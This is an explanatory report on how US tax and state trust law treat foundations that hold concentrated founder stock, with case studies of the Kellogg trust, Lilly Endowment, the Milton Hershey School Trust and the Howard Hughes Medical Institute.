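According to *Control Stock* (Abrahamson, 2020), foundations had as long as 35 years to divest, but many hurried to sell, including Kresge, Dana, Lilly and Robert Wood Johnson. The Amon G. Carter Foundation sold its newspaper and broadcasting businesses for $115 million. The Kresge and Ford foundations exchanged blocks of stock in their founders' companies. At the time, Kresge owned only 16.6 percent of its founder's company but was the largest single shareholder.

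The Kellogg Foundation wanted to keep its shares. Mawby told the senators that the trust's value had grown more than tenfold since 1935, far more than it would have grown with a third or half of its money diversified, or with all of it in bonds. Between 1967 and 1973, income from the Kellogg shares rose 66 percent, while income from the foundation's diversified investments rose 12 percent. During the 1974 market crash, the shares had lost about 6.5 percent since the start of the year, compared with 24 percent for the Standard & Poor's 500 index.

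Mawby's main complaint was about section 4942, the payout rule, which then required foundations to distribute 6 percent of their investment assets each year. He calculated that if the rule had applied since the trust began, the trust would have distributed $271 million instead of $243 million, an increase of $28 million. But to fund that increase, it would have had to sell Kellogg shares worth $201 million at the time of the hearing, leaving it about half its actual size. The payout rule applied to the foundation even though its holdings were protected from the ownership limit, so it still faced this pressure to sell.

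Mawby's figures are good evidence that this stock had been an excellent investment, but weaker evidence that foundations should generally keep their founders' shares, because a foundation tied to a failing company would have gained from selling early. The calculation also leaves out the value of what charities could have done with the additional $28 million decades sooner. And it assumes that the trust would have met the rule by selling stock, though as a large shareholder it might instead have persuaded the company to pay higher dividends.

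The foundation also took an interest in how the IRS would apply the ownership limit. In September 1979, Russell Mawby testified to the agency about excess business holdings (Mawby 1979, *Russell Mawby testimony on the proposed regulations on private foundations*). The ten-year first phase had ended a few months earlier for foundations on the shortest timetable.

### How the Kellogg stake ended in 2025

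The Kellogg Company split in 2023 into Kellanova, mainly a snack business, and WK Kellogg Co, which sold cereal in North America. A protected percentage can still apply after this kind of split. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation with a protected 25 percent of a company's votes may also keep 25 percent of the votes in a subsidiary that the company distributes to its shareholders.

When WK Kellogg Co agreed to a takeover in July 2025, the trust and the Gund family, another large shareholder, promised to support it with a combined 21.7 percent of the stock, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025). The trust alone held less than that, so its share was close to or below the ordinary 20 percent limit, and any protection left over from 1969 can have made little difference.

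The trust was also selling Kellanova shares gradually, in eight transactions of about $9 million each during July and August 2025. Two takeovers then ended its remaining interest:

| Company | Buyer | Completed | Trust's shares | Price per share | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WK Kellogg Co | Ferrero | 26 September 2025 | 13,505,159 | $23.00 | $310.6 million |
| Kellanova | Mars | 11 December 2025 | 45,097,438 | $83.50 | $3.77 billion |

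The figures come from OPI Insider's copies of the trust's securities filings for the Ferrero purchase (OPI Insider, 2025) and the Mars purchase (OPI Insider, 2025). The trust received about $4.08 billion in cash from the two purchases. Its shares in the two companies had been worth $4.28 billion in September 2024, according to PortfolioSavvy's *KELLOGG W K FOUNDATION TRUST* (2024).

The 1969 law did not force these final sales. Each buyer acquired the whole company and paid shareholders in cash. Mars announced its $36 billion offer for Kellanova in August 2024 and closed the deal three days after the European Commission approved it, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Unconditional Phase II EC Clearance for Mars in $36 Billion Acquisition* (2025).

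The foundation and the business remained tied even as the trust's percentage fell. The trustees who controlled the trust's Kellanova votes included Steven Cahillane, Kellanova's chief executive, and La June Montgomery Tabron, the foundation's president. Section 4943 limits how much of a company's stock a foundation can own, but it does not stop the same people from having roles at both.

### Why a stake acquired in 2025 does not qualify

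To use the 1969 protection, a charity must have existed on 26 May 1969 and have owned the stake, directly or indirectly, on that day. It did not have to be a private foundation then. In one of the regulation's examples, a research organization founded in 1966 owned half of a company in 1969. It was a public charity from 1970 to 1972 and became a private foundation in 1973 because it failed a limit on investment income. Its stake still qualified, but the first phase ran from May 1969, so several years of it had already passed by 1973.

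The OpenAI Foundation is also a public charity that could become a private foundation. It cannot use this rule because it was founded in 2015 and received its stake of about 26 percent in October 2025.

The law protects shares that reached a foundation after 1969 only if they came under a will signed by 26 May 1969 or a trust that was irrevocable on that date, and the terms have remained in effect ever since. For these shares, the first phase lasts ten or 15 years and starts when the foundation receives them. Congress created similar protection when it extended the ownership limit to donor-advised funds and some supporting organizations in 2006, with a cutoff of 17 August that year for existing stakes.

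A foundation that owned 26 percent of a company with one class of shares in 1969, and whose insiders never owned any, could have kept the whole stake permanently. A private foundation that acquired the same stake in 2025 would normally have to reduce it to 20 percent.

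## Lilly Endowment: jeopardizing investments and a one-stock endowment

Lilly Endowment, a private foundation in Indianapolis, has about 94 percent of its assets in shares of the drug maker Eli Lilly. The ownership limit does not force it to sell, because it owns less than a tenth of the company. The relevant federal rule is therefore section 4944, which taxes jeopardizing investments.

J.K. Lilly Sr. and his sons Eli and J.K. Jr. created the Endowment in 1937 with gifts of stock in the family business, Eli Lilly and Company. Lilly Endowment's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows total assets of $105.9 billion on 31 December 2025, including $99.1 billion of Eli Lilly stock. Most of the rest was in other companies' shares and in bonds. By the end of 2024, demand for Eli Lilly's weight-loss and diabetes drugs had made the Endowment the largest private foundation in the US, ahead of the Gates Foundation,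 according to Bloomberg's *Lilly Endowment Hits $80 Billion, Topping Gates as Largest in US* (2025).

Lilly Endowment (2026) reported in a securities filing that it owned 90,376,978 shares, or 9.6 percent, of Eli Lilly's common stock on 30 June 2026. Lilly Endowment's *Schedule 13G* (2026) lists a 9.7 percent stake three months earlier, based on the share count in the company's 2026 proxy statement. At 9.6 percent, the Endowment would have excess business holdings only if its disqualified persons owned more than 10.4 percent of the votes.

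The holding is so large because the share price rose, not because the Endowment bought more shares. Its Eli Lilly shares were worth $29.7 billion at the end of 2021, according to Lilly Endowment's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), and more than three times as much four years later. Over the same period, their recorded cost fell from $80.8 million to $78.7 million, which indicates that the Endowment was selling shares as the price rose.

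### The standard of care

The Treasury regulation *Initial taxes*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the detailed test for jeopardizing investments. An investment is jeopardizing if the foundation's managers, when making it, failed to use ordinary business care and prudence in providing for the foundation's long- and short-term financial needs.

An investment that was prudent when the foundation made it cannot later become a jeopardizing investment, even if the foundation loses everything it put in.

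The IRS looks at each investment separately but takes the whole portfolio into account. A speculative stock that would be reckless as half of an endowment may therefore be reasonable as 1 percent of it. Managers may consider the expected return, the risk of rising or falling prices, and the need to diversify across industries and types of security. But the regulation doesn't require a minimum number of holdings or limit the size of any one.

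It also bans no type of investment outright. Instead, it lists some that the IRS will examine closely:

- trading securities on margin, which means partly with borrowed money
- trading commodity futures
- working interests in oil and gas wells, whose owners share the costs of drilling and production
- buying puts, calls and straddles, which are kinds of options
- buying warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a set price
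- selling short, which is a bet that a price will fall

The list is relevant to the OpenAI Foundation because the foundation holds a warrant. The list does not include ordinary shares in an established company or a portfolio that consists mostly of one stock.

In the regulation's main example, a foundation with $100,000 buys three stocks at favorable prices. It invests $5,000 in Company X, which has a long record of good earnings. It invests $10,000 in Company Y, which has a promising product but erratic results and too little capital, and has never paid a dividend. It invests $8,000 in Company Z, a young business whose new product competes with an established one. The investment in X is acceptable, but those in Y and Z may be jeopardizing. The IRS's *Investments That Jeopardize Charitable Purposes*, a 1988 staff training text, notes that Y and Z provided no income and together made up 18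 percent of the portfolio.

The investment in Y would not be jeopardizing if the foundation bought newly issued shares and the money would solve the company's capital shortage. Nor would the investment in Z if the company had substantial orders and managers who had started successful businesses before. A foundation may even put part of its money into undeveloped land if a well-qualified manager chose the land after careful research and other investments cover the foundation's short-term needs. None of these examples involves a sound company whose stock makes up nearly the whole portfolio.

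Compliance with section 4944 does not excuse a foundation from state law, which can impose its own duty to diversify.

### The taxes on foundations and managers

The U.S. Code's *Taxes on investments which jeopardize charitable purpose* (2011) sets two levels of tax:

| | Foundation | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tax | 10 percent of the investment, charged again for every full or partial tax year that the taxable period covers | 10 percent on the same basis for managers who knowingly took part, up to $10,000 per investment |
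| Additional tax | 25 percent of the amount invested, if the foundation has not removed it from jeopardy by the end of the taxable period | 5 percent for managers who refused to agree to the removal, up to $20,000 per investment |

Congress doubled the initial rates and both caps in 2006, so the regulation's own examples use figures that are out of date.

The taxable period works as it does for excess business holdings, except that it begins when the foundation makes the investment and ends early if the foundation removes the money from jeopardy. To do that, the foundation must dispose of the investment and put the proceeds into something that is not jeopardizing.

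Because part of a year counts as a full year, the tax can add up quickly. In an example from the 1988 training text, a foundation buys $100,000 of unsuitable bonds on 31 December 1984, and the IRS mails a notice of deficiency on 2 January 1987. That period is just over two years but falls across four tax years, so at the current rate the foundation would owe $40,000. If it had sold the bonds in January 1985 and reinvested the money soundly, it would owe $20,000.

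The same reasonable-cause relief from the initial tax is available as for excess business holdings, according to the IRS.

The caps on managers' taxes apply to all the managers together, and the IRS can collect the full amount from any one of them. A $100,000 investment reaches the first cap within a year. The penalty is therefore trivial for managers of a large foundation compared with the sums they invest, but the foundation's own tax has no cap. An imprudent investment of $1 billion would cost the foundation $100 million a year in initial tax and its managers at most $10,000 in total.

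Managers owe the initial tax only if they actually knew the relevant facts, were aware that the investment might break the federal rules, and either knew that it did or negligently failed to find out. A manager who relies on a reasoned written opinion from a lawyer, or on written advice from a qualified investment adviser, ordinarily does not owe the tax, even if the advice was wrong. To rely on a lawyer's opinion, the manager must first have disclosed all the facts to the lawyer, and the opinion must do more than recite the facts and state a conclusion.

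### Why the tax seldom reaches inherited stock

Section 4944 applies to investments that a foundation makes, so the regulation excludes shares and other investments that someone else made and later gave to the foundation. If the foundation pays something for them, only that payment counts. For example, a foundation that pays a donor $1 million for shares worth $10 million has invested $1 million under section 4944.

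Keeping the shares afterward is not a new investment either, however much the foundation depends on them. But the foundation does make a new investment if it changes the form or terms of what it holds. In another example from the training text, a company has repaid part of a $500,000 loan from a foundation, and the foundation agrees to lend the full amount again and extend the deadline. This counts as a new loan, so the foundation's managers must consider the company's condition on the day of the change.

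Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special rules for investments made prior to January 1, 1970*, section 4944 does not apply to investments that a foundation made before 1970 unless their form or terms change. A foundation that exchanges such an investment for another normally has to meet the standard on the date of the exchange, but the rules make an exception for corporate reorganizations, which are mergers and restructurings of the kinds defined in the tax code.

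If another drug maker acquired Eli Lilly in a merger of this kind and paid with its own shares, the Endowment could keep the new shares without having to show that they were a prudent investment. If the buyer paid cash, as the buyers of the two Kellogg companies did, the Endowment's managers would have to use ordinary care in reinvesting the money.

These rules protect nearly all of the Lilly fortune because it came from the founders' gifts, but they do not protect investments the Endowment buys itself. It spent $5.3 billion on investments in 2025, and its managers had to choose each one prudently. If they had used that money to buy more Eli Lilly shares, the IRS could have questioned whether a careful manager would add to a stock that already made up 94 percent of the portfolio.

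### Rulings on concentrated portfolios

Before 1969, the government's main penalty for a charity's bad investments was to revoke its tax exemption, which courts were reluctant to allow. The 1988 training text discusses three cases, and the government lost all of them. In one, a charity had bought $277,000 of notes secured by a distillery, partly with borrowed money. The court accepted the purchase because the notes had ample security and paid a reasonable return.

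*Samuel Friedland Foundation* (1956) is the case closest to Lilly's situation. The foundation owned about $1 million of stock in its founder's business and about $900,000 of mortgages, so roughly half of its portfolio depended on one company. A federal court in New Jersey found that the evidence, which included the founder's persuasive testimony about the stock's value, did not show any danger to the foundation's charitable purpose. Because the government presented no evidence that the investments were risky, the decision only modestly supports holding a concentrated portfolio.

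In a more recent memorandum, *Private Benefit, Indirect Self-Dealing, Correction, and Jeopardizing Investments*, Giuliano (2025) advised IRS colleagues about a married couple's foundation, which had lent substantially all its assets to two companies that one spouse had founded. The loans were unsecured, and one company repeatedly missed its interest payments. Giuliano concluded that the foundation had made jeopardizing investments when it changed the terms of that company's loans. According to Ezel's *Chief Counsel Advice 202504014* (2025), the founder, signing for both sides, had cut the interest rate and given the company longer to repay, and the foundation received nothing in return.

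The portfolio's concentration did count against the couple under a different rule, because it helped to show that the foundation served the founder's private interests, which is incompatible with tax exemption. The memorandum is not a precedent, and its facts are very different from those of a gift of shares in a listed company that the foundation does not run.

The 1988 training text acknowledges that the tax on jeopardizing investments had raised very little money. IRS officials took this as a sign that the tax was deterring such investments, but it could equally mean that the standard was so flexible that the IRS could rarely prove a violation.

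Federal law therefore lets a private foundation keep nearly all its money in one stock if its share of the company is small enough, at least where the stock was a gift. Lilly Endowment, the largest US private foundation by assets at the end of 2024, does this and discloses it in its audited accounts.

### Investments made for a charitable purpose

Section 4944, like the ownership limit, exempts program-related investments, so a foundation may make one that no prudent investor would make. The investment's main purpose must be charitable, meaning that it significantly furthers the foundation's charitable work and that the foundation would not have made it except for that reason. Producing income or gain must not be a significant purpose, and the investment must not be meant to influence legislation or elections.

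A foundation can lend cheaply to a large listed company to persuade it to open a plant in a deprived area it would otherwise avoid. The recipient does not have to be a small neighborhood business that cannot borrow elsewhere.

Spending its dividends on education, religion and community development does not by itself qualify Lilly Endowment for this exemption. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation buys $100,000 of ordinary shares and uses the dividends for its charitable work. The investment is not program-related because owning the shares does not itself further that work, even though the income does.

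Owning part of a drug company can qualify. In another example, a foundation buys shares in a subsidiary set up to develop a vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poor people in developing countries. Drug companies will not develop the vaccine themselves because the likely return is too low. The subsidiary agrees to sell the vaccine to poor people in those countries at an affordable price and to publish its research, and the foundation accepts a lower expected return than the market would demand for the same risk. Without commitments like these, a foundation would find it much harder to show that it bought drug company shares mainly for charity.

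A profitable investment can still be program-related. If investors interested only in profit would accept the same terms, that is evidence against program-related status, but it is not conclusive. In the regulation's example, a foundation buys shares in a new recycling company in a developing country on the same terms as the company's first commercial investors. The shares could earn a high return, but they qualify because the foundation's main aim is to reduce pollution and the company could not raise enough money elsewhere.

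The exemption normally continues if the foundation changes the terms to protect its money when the company gets into trouble. It can end after a critical change in circumstances, for example if the investment begins to serve the managers' private purposes. After learning of such a change, the foundation has at least 30 days before the initial tax can apply.

Many foundations want investments that support their mission and also earn money. These are usually called mission-related investments, and they are not program-related because income or growth is a significant purpose. The IRS's *Investments Made for Charitable Purposes* (Notice 2015-62) explains how section 4944 treats them. Managers may consider how an investment relates to the foundation's charitable purposes and accept a lower expected return than an unrelated investment would offer. They also need not choose the lowest risk or the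 assets that are easiest to sell.

Unlike program-related investments, which the law exempts from section 4944, these investments remain subject to it under the notice, so managers must still use ordinary business care and prudence. The notice covers only section 4944, so it does not allow a foundation to exceed the ownership limit.

### Whether the Endowment should diversify

The Lilly Endowment annual report calls the founders' gifts of stock "a financial bedrock." The best argument for keeping the stock is probably the Endowment's record. If it had sold its Eli Lilly shares at the end of 2021, it would have missed a more than threefold rise in their value and would have far less to give away today. The Endowment is also rich enough to survive a crash. If the share price had halved at the end of 2025, it would still have had about $56 billion.

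Holding the stock turned out well, but as with Kellogg's defense of its own stock in 1974, that doesn't show it was a good bet beforehand. The same fall in the share price would have wiped out 47 percent of the Endowment's assets. Under the 5 percent payout rule, its minimum grants would eventually drop by about $2.5 billion a year. Indiana would be especially exposed, because charitable work there received 59 percent of the grants the Endowment paid in 2025. Eli Lilly is based in Indianapolis, so a crisis at the company could also hurt the local economy just as the Endowment had less to give.

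Tax is only a small obstacle to selling. The Endowment pays 1.39 percent on its net investment income, including gains from sales. It records a liability of about $1.4 billion for tax on its unrealized gains, which is small compared with its $99 billion holding. Selling so much stock quickly could push down the price, which is a reason to sell gradually rather than keep it all.

The payout rule already makes the Endowment sell investments to pay for its grants, but it doesn't require the Endowment to diversify. In 2025 the Endowment received $792 million in dividends and interest and paid out $3.85 billion in grants. Yet Eli Lilly stock made up 93.6 percent of its assets at both the beginning and end of the year. Much of the money from sales went to charities instead of into other investments, and the remaining shares rose in value.

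## Hershey: a school that controls a public company

The Milton Hershey School Trust controls 79 percent of the votes in the Hershey Company, the chocolate maker, but owes no tax on excess business holdings. It is exempt because it is part of a school, and section 4943, which imposes the tax, does not apply to schools. People often mistakenly cite the trust's stake as a holding that Congress grandfathered in 1969.

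Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine founded the school for orphan boys in 1909, in the Pennsylvania town he was building around his factory. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) traces the trust's stake to 1918, when Hershey gave it nearly everything he owned, including company stock worth $60 million. In 2017 the school had about 2,000 students, all from families in need. It houses and teaches its students for free.

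### Why the ownership limit does not apply

The school and the trust file one tax return as a single charity. According to their return for the year to July 2017, which appears in Civic Intelligence's *Milton Hershey School and School Trust*, the Hersheys set up the school itself as a trust. A trustee, the Hershey Trust Company, holds all the property and investments, and a board of managers runs the school.

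The charity's July 2024 return identifies it as a school, according to ProPublica's *Milton Hershey School & School Trust*. A directory entry based on IRS data, also titled *Milton Hershey School & School Trust*, shows that the IRS classifies the charity under section 170(b)(1)(A)(ii), the provision for schools, and does not require it to file the return for private foundations.

Klick and Sitkoff explain the exemption slightly differently, describing the trust as a supporting organization, a charity that exists to benefit a public charity. They say Congress evidently created the exemption for supporting organizations partly for Hershey, which may be why people think of the stake as grandfathered. But grandfathering protected only particular stakes from 1969, while the supporting organization category is permanent and open to any charity that meets the conditions.

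School status is also the safer of the two exemptions, because the ownership limit has covered some supporting organizations since 2006 but has never covered schools.

The trust has 79 percent of the votes today, which is further evidence that it does not rely on the 1969 transition rule. After its first phase, that rule allowed a foundation to hold at most 51 percent.

As a school, the charity is also exempt from the 5 percent payout rule. The school and trust had $23.4 billion in assets in July 2024, so a 5 percent payout would have been more than $1 billion a year. They spent $370 million, less than their investment income of $627 million, so they can run the school without selling any Hershey shares.

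### How 28 percent of the shares carries 79 percent of the votes

The Hershey Company has two classes of stock. The Hershey Company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026) gives these figures for 6 March 2026:

| | Common stock | Class B stock |
|---|---|---|
| Votes per share | 1 | 10 |
| Shares outstanding | 148,077,438 | 54,613,514 |
| Shares held for the school trust | 2,066,119 | 54,612,012 |

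The trust owns 28.0 percent of all the shares, which is its economic stake in the company. When the two classes vote together, the trustee has 79.0 percent of the votes, including a negligible number from shares it owns for itself. On matters where common shareholders vote separately, it has only 1.42 percent.

Three of the company's 11 directors, including the chairman, also sit on the trustee's board. The company needs the trustee's approval to issue shares or do anything else that would end the trust's voting majority.

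The trust's votes can hide disagreement among other investors. In 2025, executive pay received more than 95 percent of the combined vote but only about 72 percent of the common stock vote. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at The Hershey Company* describes a shareholder proposal for the company to report all its voting results by share class.

The trust could sell a lot of stock without losing control. It can sell Class B shares by first converting them one for one into common shares. All the remaining Class B stock converts automatically if the trust stops holding more than half of that class, or if its stake falls below 15 percent of the company's total shares. On the March 2026 figures, the trust could sell about 26 million shares, or 46 percent of its holding, before reaching 15 percent. If the shares it kept were all Class B, it would still have about 64 percent of the votes. Below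 15 percent, its voting share would match its economic stake.

### The duty to diversify under state law

Section 4944, the federal rule on jeopardizing investments, also applies only to private foundations, so state trust law, rather than either federal rule, governs what the Hershey trustees do with their stock. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law that many states have adopted, requires trustees to diversify unless special circumstances mean the trust is better served by not diversifying. Klick and Sitkoff say that modern trust law treats a failure to diversify as close to an automatic breach of duty.

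Investors earn no extra expected return for a risk they could easily have avoided. Suppose ten companies in different industries have the same expected return and the same variance, a measure of how widely returns swing. If their returns are independent, an equal investment in all ten has the same expected return as an investment in one, but only a tenth of the variance. A trust that owns just one of them takes more risk without a higher expected return.

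Pennsylvania adopted the Act in 1999 but excluded existing trusts from its explicit duty to diversify. The Hershey trustees still had a general duty of prudence, which Klick and Sitkoff think would usually lead to the same result. The trust's founding deed allowed the trustees to diversify, since it gave them "full power and authority" over investments and did not require them to keep the company.

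The state attorney general enforces these duties. This is especially important at Hershey because the people in charge choose their own successors. The trust owns all the stock of the Hershey Trust Company, whose directors appoint the school's managers from among themselves. In July 2017, the same nine people made up both boards. The school also operates with little public oversight because it does not depend on donations or take government money, according to Spotlight PA (2021).

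### The attempted sale in 2002

In 2002, the trust had 57 percent of its assets in Hershey stock. The collapse of technology shares and the Enron scandal had reportedly made the trustees more aware of the danger of relying on one company. The attorney general's office had been investigating complaints about the trustees from the school's alumni. At meetings in December 2001, officials from the office reportedly urged the trustees to diversify. The officials did not recommend selling the company.

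On 25 July 2002, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the trustees planned to sell the company. They had rejected alternatives, including a plan for the company to buy back some of the trust's shares at a premium. The company's chief executive, Richard Lenny, publicly opposed the sale and said he had offered the trust other ways to diversify.

Residents and workers feared that a buyer would close the local factories. They held a rally under the slogan "Derail the Sale," and six former trustees spoke out against the plan. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was the Republican candidate for governor that year, opposed the sale, as did his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell.

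Fisher asked the trustees on 6 August to find another way to diversify. They refused, saying their duty to protect the trust required them to continue. On 12 August, he petitioned the county Orphans' Court, which supervises trusts, to require its approval for any sale. On 23 August, he asked for an injunction to stop the sale while the court considered the case.

His main witness at the hearing on 3 September was Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of the company. Zimmerman predicted that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and close less efficient plants, probably starting with the main Hershey factory, which was almost a hundred years old. The trustees' investment adviser testified that the trust's portfolio was twice as risky as that of a typical college or school, but acknowledged that it had always produced enough income for the school.

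The judge granted the injunction the next day. In an opinion published on 10 September, he found that a sale would probably lead to job losses and harm the community. He also thought the school did not need the sale, because the trust's income had always exceeded its costs. Past income is a weak answer to the case for diversifying, which rested on what might happen to the company later.

On appeal, Fisher's office accepted that the trust was imprudently concentrated and that diversifying would be desirable, but said the trust did not have to do so within days or weeks. It argued more broadly that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that harms the public. The trustees replied that a charitable trust benefits the public by carrying out its stated purpose. The Hersheys' deed named the school as the only beneficiary and did not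 mention the town's economy or the company's workers.

The trustees had the better reading of the deed. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls Fisher's theory novel and says the case reversed basic principles of trust law. The theory also has no obvious limit. If everyone affected by a sale is a beneficiary, an attorney general could object to almost any large sale that threatened local jobs.

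The appeals court heard arguments on 11 September. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for Hershey, according to Lincoln Daily News, but the trustees abandoned the sale later that month.

### What the failed sale cost

Hershey's share price rose and fell with the prospects of a sale:

| Date in 2002 | Event | Closing price |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Last trading day before the news | $62.50 |
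| 25 July | The plan becomes public | $78.30 |
| 5 August | Opposition has grown, with a rally three days earlier | $72.37 |
| 3 September | Court hearing | $75.60 |
| 4 September | Injunction | $72.51 |
| Later in September | The trustees abandon the sale | $65.00 |

Klick and Sitkoff measured these reactions with an event study, which estimates how a share would have moved without the news, given the wider market, and compares that with its actual movement. The difference is called the abnormal return. They also compared Hershey with its competitors. Because they studied only one company, they ran additional tests of whether such large movements could have occurred by chance.

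They found an abnormal gain of more than 25 percent when the plan became public and an abnormal loss of nearly 12 percent when the trustees dropped it. They estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders as a whole about $2.7 billion. The trust owned about a third of the company, so it lost roughly $850 million, or 15 percent of the trust's total value. The trust's loss equaled $67,000 for each resident of Hershey, or $62,000 for each of the company's workers.

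In their interpretation, the trustees had supervised the company poorly. A good controlling shareholder would already have made management do whatever the market expected from a new owner, so news of a sale would not have raised the share price so much.

One objection is that buyers usually pay extra for control, even of a well-run company. Klick and Sitkoff accept that the gain might have come from a buyer's ability to combine the businesses, or from a buyer overpaying, but they reply that the trust gave up the money either way. This is a good answer as far as the trust's $850 million loss is concerned. The trust may have lost more, since by September the share price already reflected some doubt that the sale would happen.

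The reply is less convincing for their larger claim that blocking the sale made society as a whole worse off. If a buyer overpays, Hershey's shareholders gain at the expense of the buyer's shareholders. If the buyer profits by closing plants, part of the gain comes at the expense of workers and their towns. The $2.7 billion measures what Hershey's shareholders lost, without subtracting what others would have lost from a sale.

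Share prices also don't reflect everything residents value. August Memmi, a member of the township's board of supervisors, told Florida Trend that the community would lose its identity without the company. But the trust's control did not guarantee local jobs. In 2007, the company announced plant closings and layoffs in the United States and a new factory in Mexico.

The charity's assets have grown about fourfold since 2002, so the failed sale did not ruin the school. The trustees may still have been right to want to diversify, because the reinvested proceeds would probably have grown too.

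### Pennsylvania's response

While the case was in court, Fisher's office drafted a bill requiring trustees of charitable trusts to consider the community when they make investment decisions, and the legislature passed it later in 2002. The law also requires trustees to notify the attorney general before a transaction that would end a charitable trust's voting control of a public company it received from its founder. The attorney general can then ask a court to block the transaction.

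The law still allows the trust to sell and keeps the general duty of prudence. But it makes selling control much harder to defend than in 2002, when the trustees could argue that the town's economy was legally irrelevant. It also gives buyers a reason to stay away, because the state could block a deal after months of negotiation.

The case shows how much state officials can influence a charity's investments when federal tax law doesn't address them. Within nine months, the same attorney general's office urged the Hershey trustees to diversify and went to court to stop them from doing so by selling the company. The two positions were compatible in principle, because the trust could have sold some shares and kept control, but a partial sale would not have earned the premium that buyers were prepared to pay for the whole company. A charity elsewhere could face different pressures, since each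 state has its own trust law and attorney general. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, answers to officials in California and Delaware.

### Settlement, takeover offers and recent sales

The attorney general's office intervened again in 2016, this time over how the trust was run. In a settlement that July, the trustees accepted limits on their terms and pay. Three managers left that December, and three others joined in April 2017. The charity's return for that year states that the managers' pay follows an agreement with the attorney general, and that they need the office's written approval to change their conflict-of-interest policy. The settlement did not require the trust to sell any Hershey stock.

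Sitkoff was still criticizing the concentration at the time, telling Lincoln Daily News that it exposed needy children to "needless risk." The outlet suggested that a more stable board might be more willing to reconsider the holding.

In June 2016, the month before the settlement, Mondelez, the maker of Oreo cookies, offered about $23 billion for the Hershey Company. The company's board rejected the offer, and Mondelez gave up in August. Mondelez tried again in late 2024, but the trust considered the price too low. The trust holds nearly four-fifths of the votes, so it can refuse any buyer, whatever the other shareholders want.

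Hershey has also tried to expand by buying other companies. According to Firey (2018), it bid for the British chocolate maker Cadbury in 2010 because it wanted to depend less on the US economy, but it lost to Kraft. A purchase like this could make the company less risky, but the trust would still have much of its money in one stock.

The trust has reduced its stake in the company slowly, from 32 percent in 2002 to 28 percent in March 2026. At the end-of-2025 share price of $181.98, its shares were worth about $10.3 billion. That is about 44 percent of the assets the charity reported in July 2024, compared with 57 percent in 2002. The 44 percent figure is approximate because the share price and the asset total come from different dates.

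The trustee adopted a trading plan for Hershey shares in March 2026. Such plans set the terms of sales in advance, which helps protect shareholders with inside knowledge from accusations of trading on it. The trustee may already have begun selling by the end of that month. *Hershey Trust Co* (2026), a summary of the trustee's securities filing, shows that its Class B holding rose 14.2 percent in value in the first quarter, while its common stock holding rose only 7.6 percent. If both classes had the same price per share, the common stock holding fell by roughly 120,000 shares, about 0.2 percent of the trustee's total stake.

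Sales on this scale barely affect the trust's control, so they do not trigger the 2002 law's notice requirement. They also do little to diversify its assets. The trust could diversify much more and still keep control by selling the full 26 million shares. That would have raised about $4.8 billion at the end-2025 price, before any discount for selling so many.

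## Howard Hughes Medical Institute: a research charity that sold its aircraft company

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) owned all of Hughes Aircraft, a major US defense contractor, from 1953 until it sold the company to General Motors in 1985. Like the Hershey school, HHMI claimed that its work made it a public charity, which would exempt it from the ownership limit. Its claim was much weaker than the school's because it had to do enough medical research to qualify, and the IRS argued for years that it did not.

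HHMI is probably the closest US precedent for a charity that controlled a strategically important technology company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *GM to Purchase Hughes Aircraft* (1985), Hughes Aircraft was the largest maker of radar and satellites and the second-largest maker of tactical missiles. It had almost 74,000 employees and sales of $4.9 billion in 1984.

### How a medical charity came to own a missile maker

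According to Brinkley's New York Times article *The Richest Foundation* (1986), the aviator and businessman Howard Hughes created HHMI to get out of trouble with the Pentagon. In 1953 Hughes wouldn't make important decisions at his main company, Hughes Tool, or let his executives make them, and senior staff were threatening to resign. The Air Force secretary gave him 90 days to fix the problem or lose his defense contracts. On the last day, Hughes moved the aircraft division into a new company, gave all its stock to HHMI, a new medical charity, and made himself the charity's only trustee.

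Hughes received millions of dollars in tax deductions, but HHMI spent very little on medical research. It began with $18 million of debt, and for ten years most of the money it received from Hughes Aircraft went back to Hughes Tool, which Hughes owned. HHMI spent less than $45,000 on research in its first full year and less than $5 million in total by the end of 1963.

In 1955 the IRS ruled that HHMI was "merely a device for siphoning off otherwise taxable income." It reversed itself in 1957 and recognized HHMI as a tax-exempt charity, less than three months after Hughes lent Vice President Richard Nixon's brother $205,000 interest-free. Brinkley found no apparent reason for the change. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that the loan caused the reversal.

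### What a medical research organization must do

To stay outside the private foundation rules after 1969, HHMI had to qualify as a medical research organization.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires that medical research be the organization's principal purpose or function, and that the organization be directly engaged in "the continuous active conduct of medical research in conjunction with a hospital." Paying other people to do research is not enough, so HHMI employs scientists itself and places them in laboratories at universities and hospitals. HHMI told its researchers in a speech that it was legally responsible for all their work.

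HHMI must also spend at least 3.5 percent of its endowment each year on direct medical research and related overhead, according to its *2011 Annual Report* (2011). Grants and the cost of managing investments do not count toward this minimum.

Like a school, a charity that meets these conditions is exempt from section 4943 and does not need public donations to keep its status. Contributions made up 0.1 percent of HHMI's revenue in the year to August 2025, according to ProPublica's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*.

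The 3.5 percent requirement can still make it hard for a charity to keep a large company. The required amount rises with the value of the endowment, and HHMI's endowment was Hughes Aircraft. If the company became more valuable but paid out little cash, HHMI could fall short.

### The dispute over HHMI's research spending

According to Wernick (2018), in *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, HHMI and the IRS disagreed about what HHMI was worth, whether it was a private foundation, and whether its laboratories at MIT and Caltech, which had no affiliated hospital, should count.

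The value was hard to settle because Hughes Aircraft had no other shareholders and therefore no market price. Brinkley's spending figures show how much depended on it:

| Year | HHMI's spending | Endowment for which this is 3.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | About $1.8 million | $51 million |
| 1981 | $18 million | $514 million |
| 1982 | $39.5 million | $1.13 billion |
| 1983 | $56 million | $1.6 billion |
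| 1986 (planned) | $180 million | $5.14 billion |

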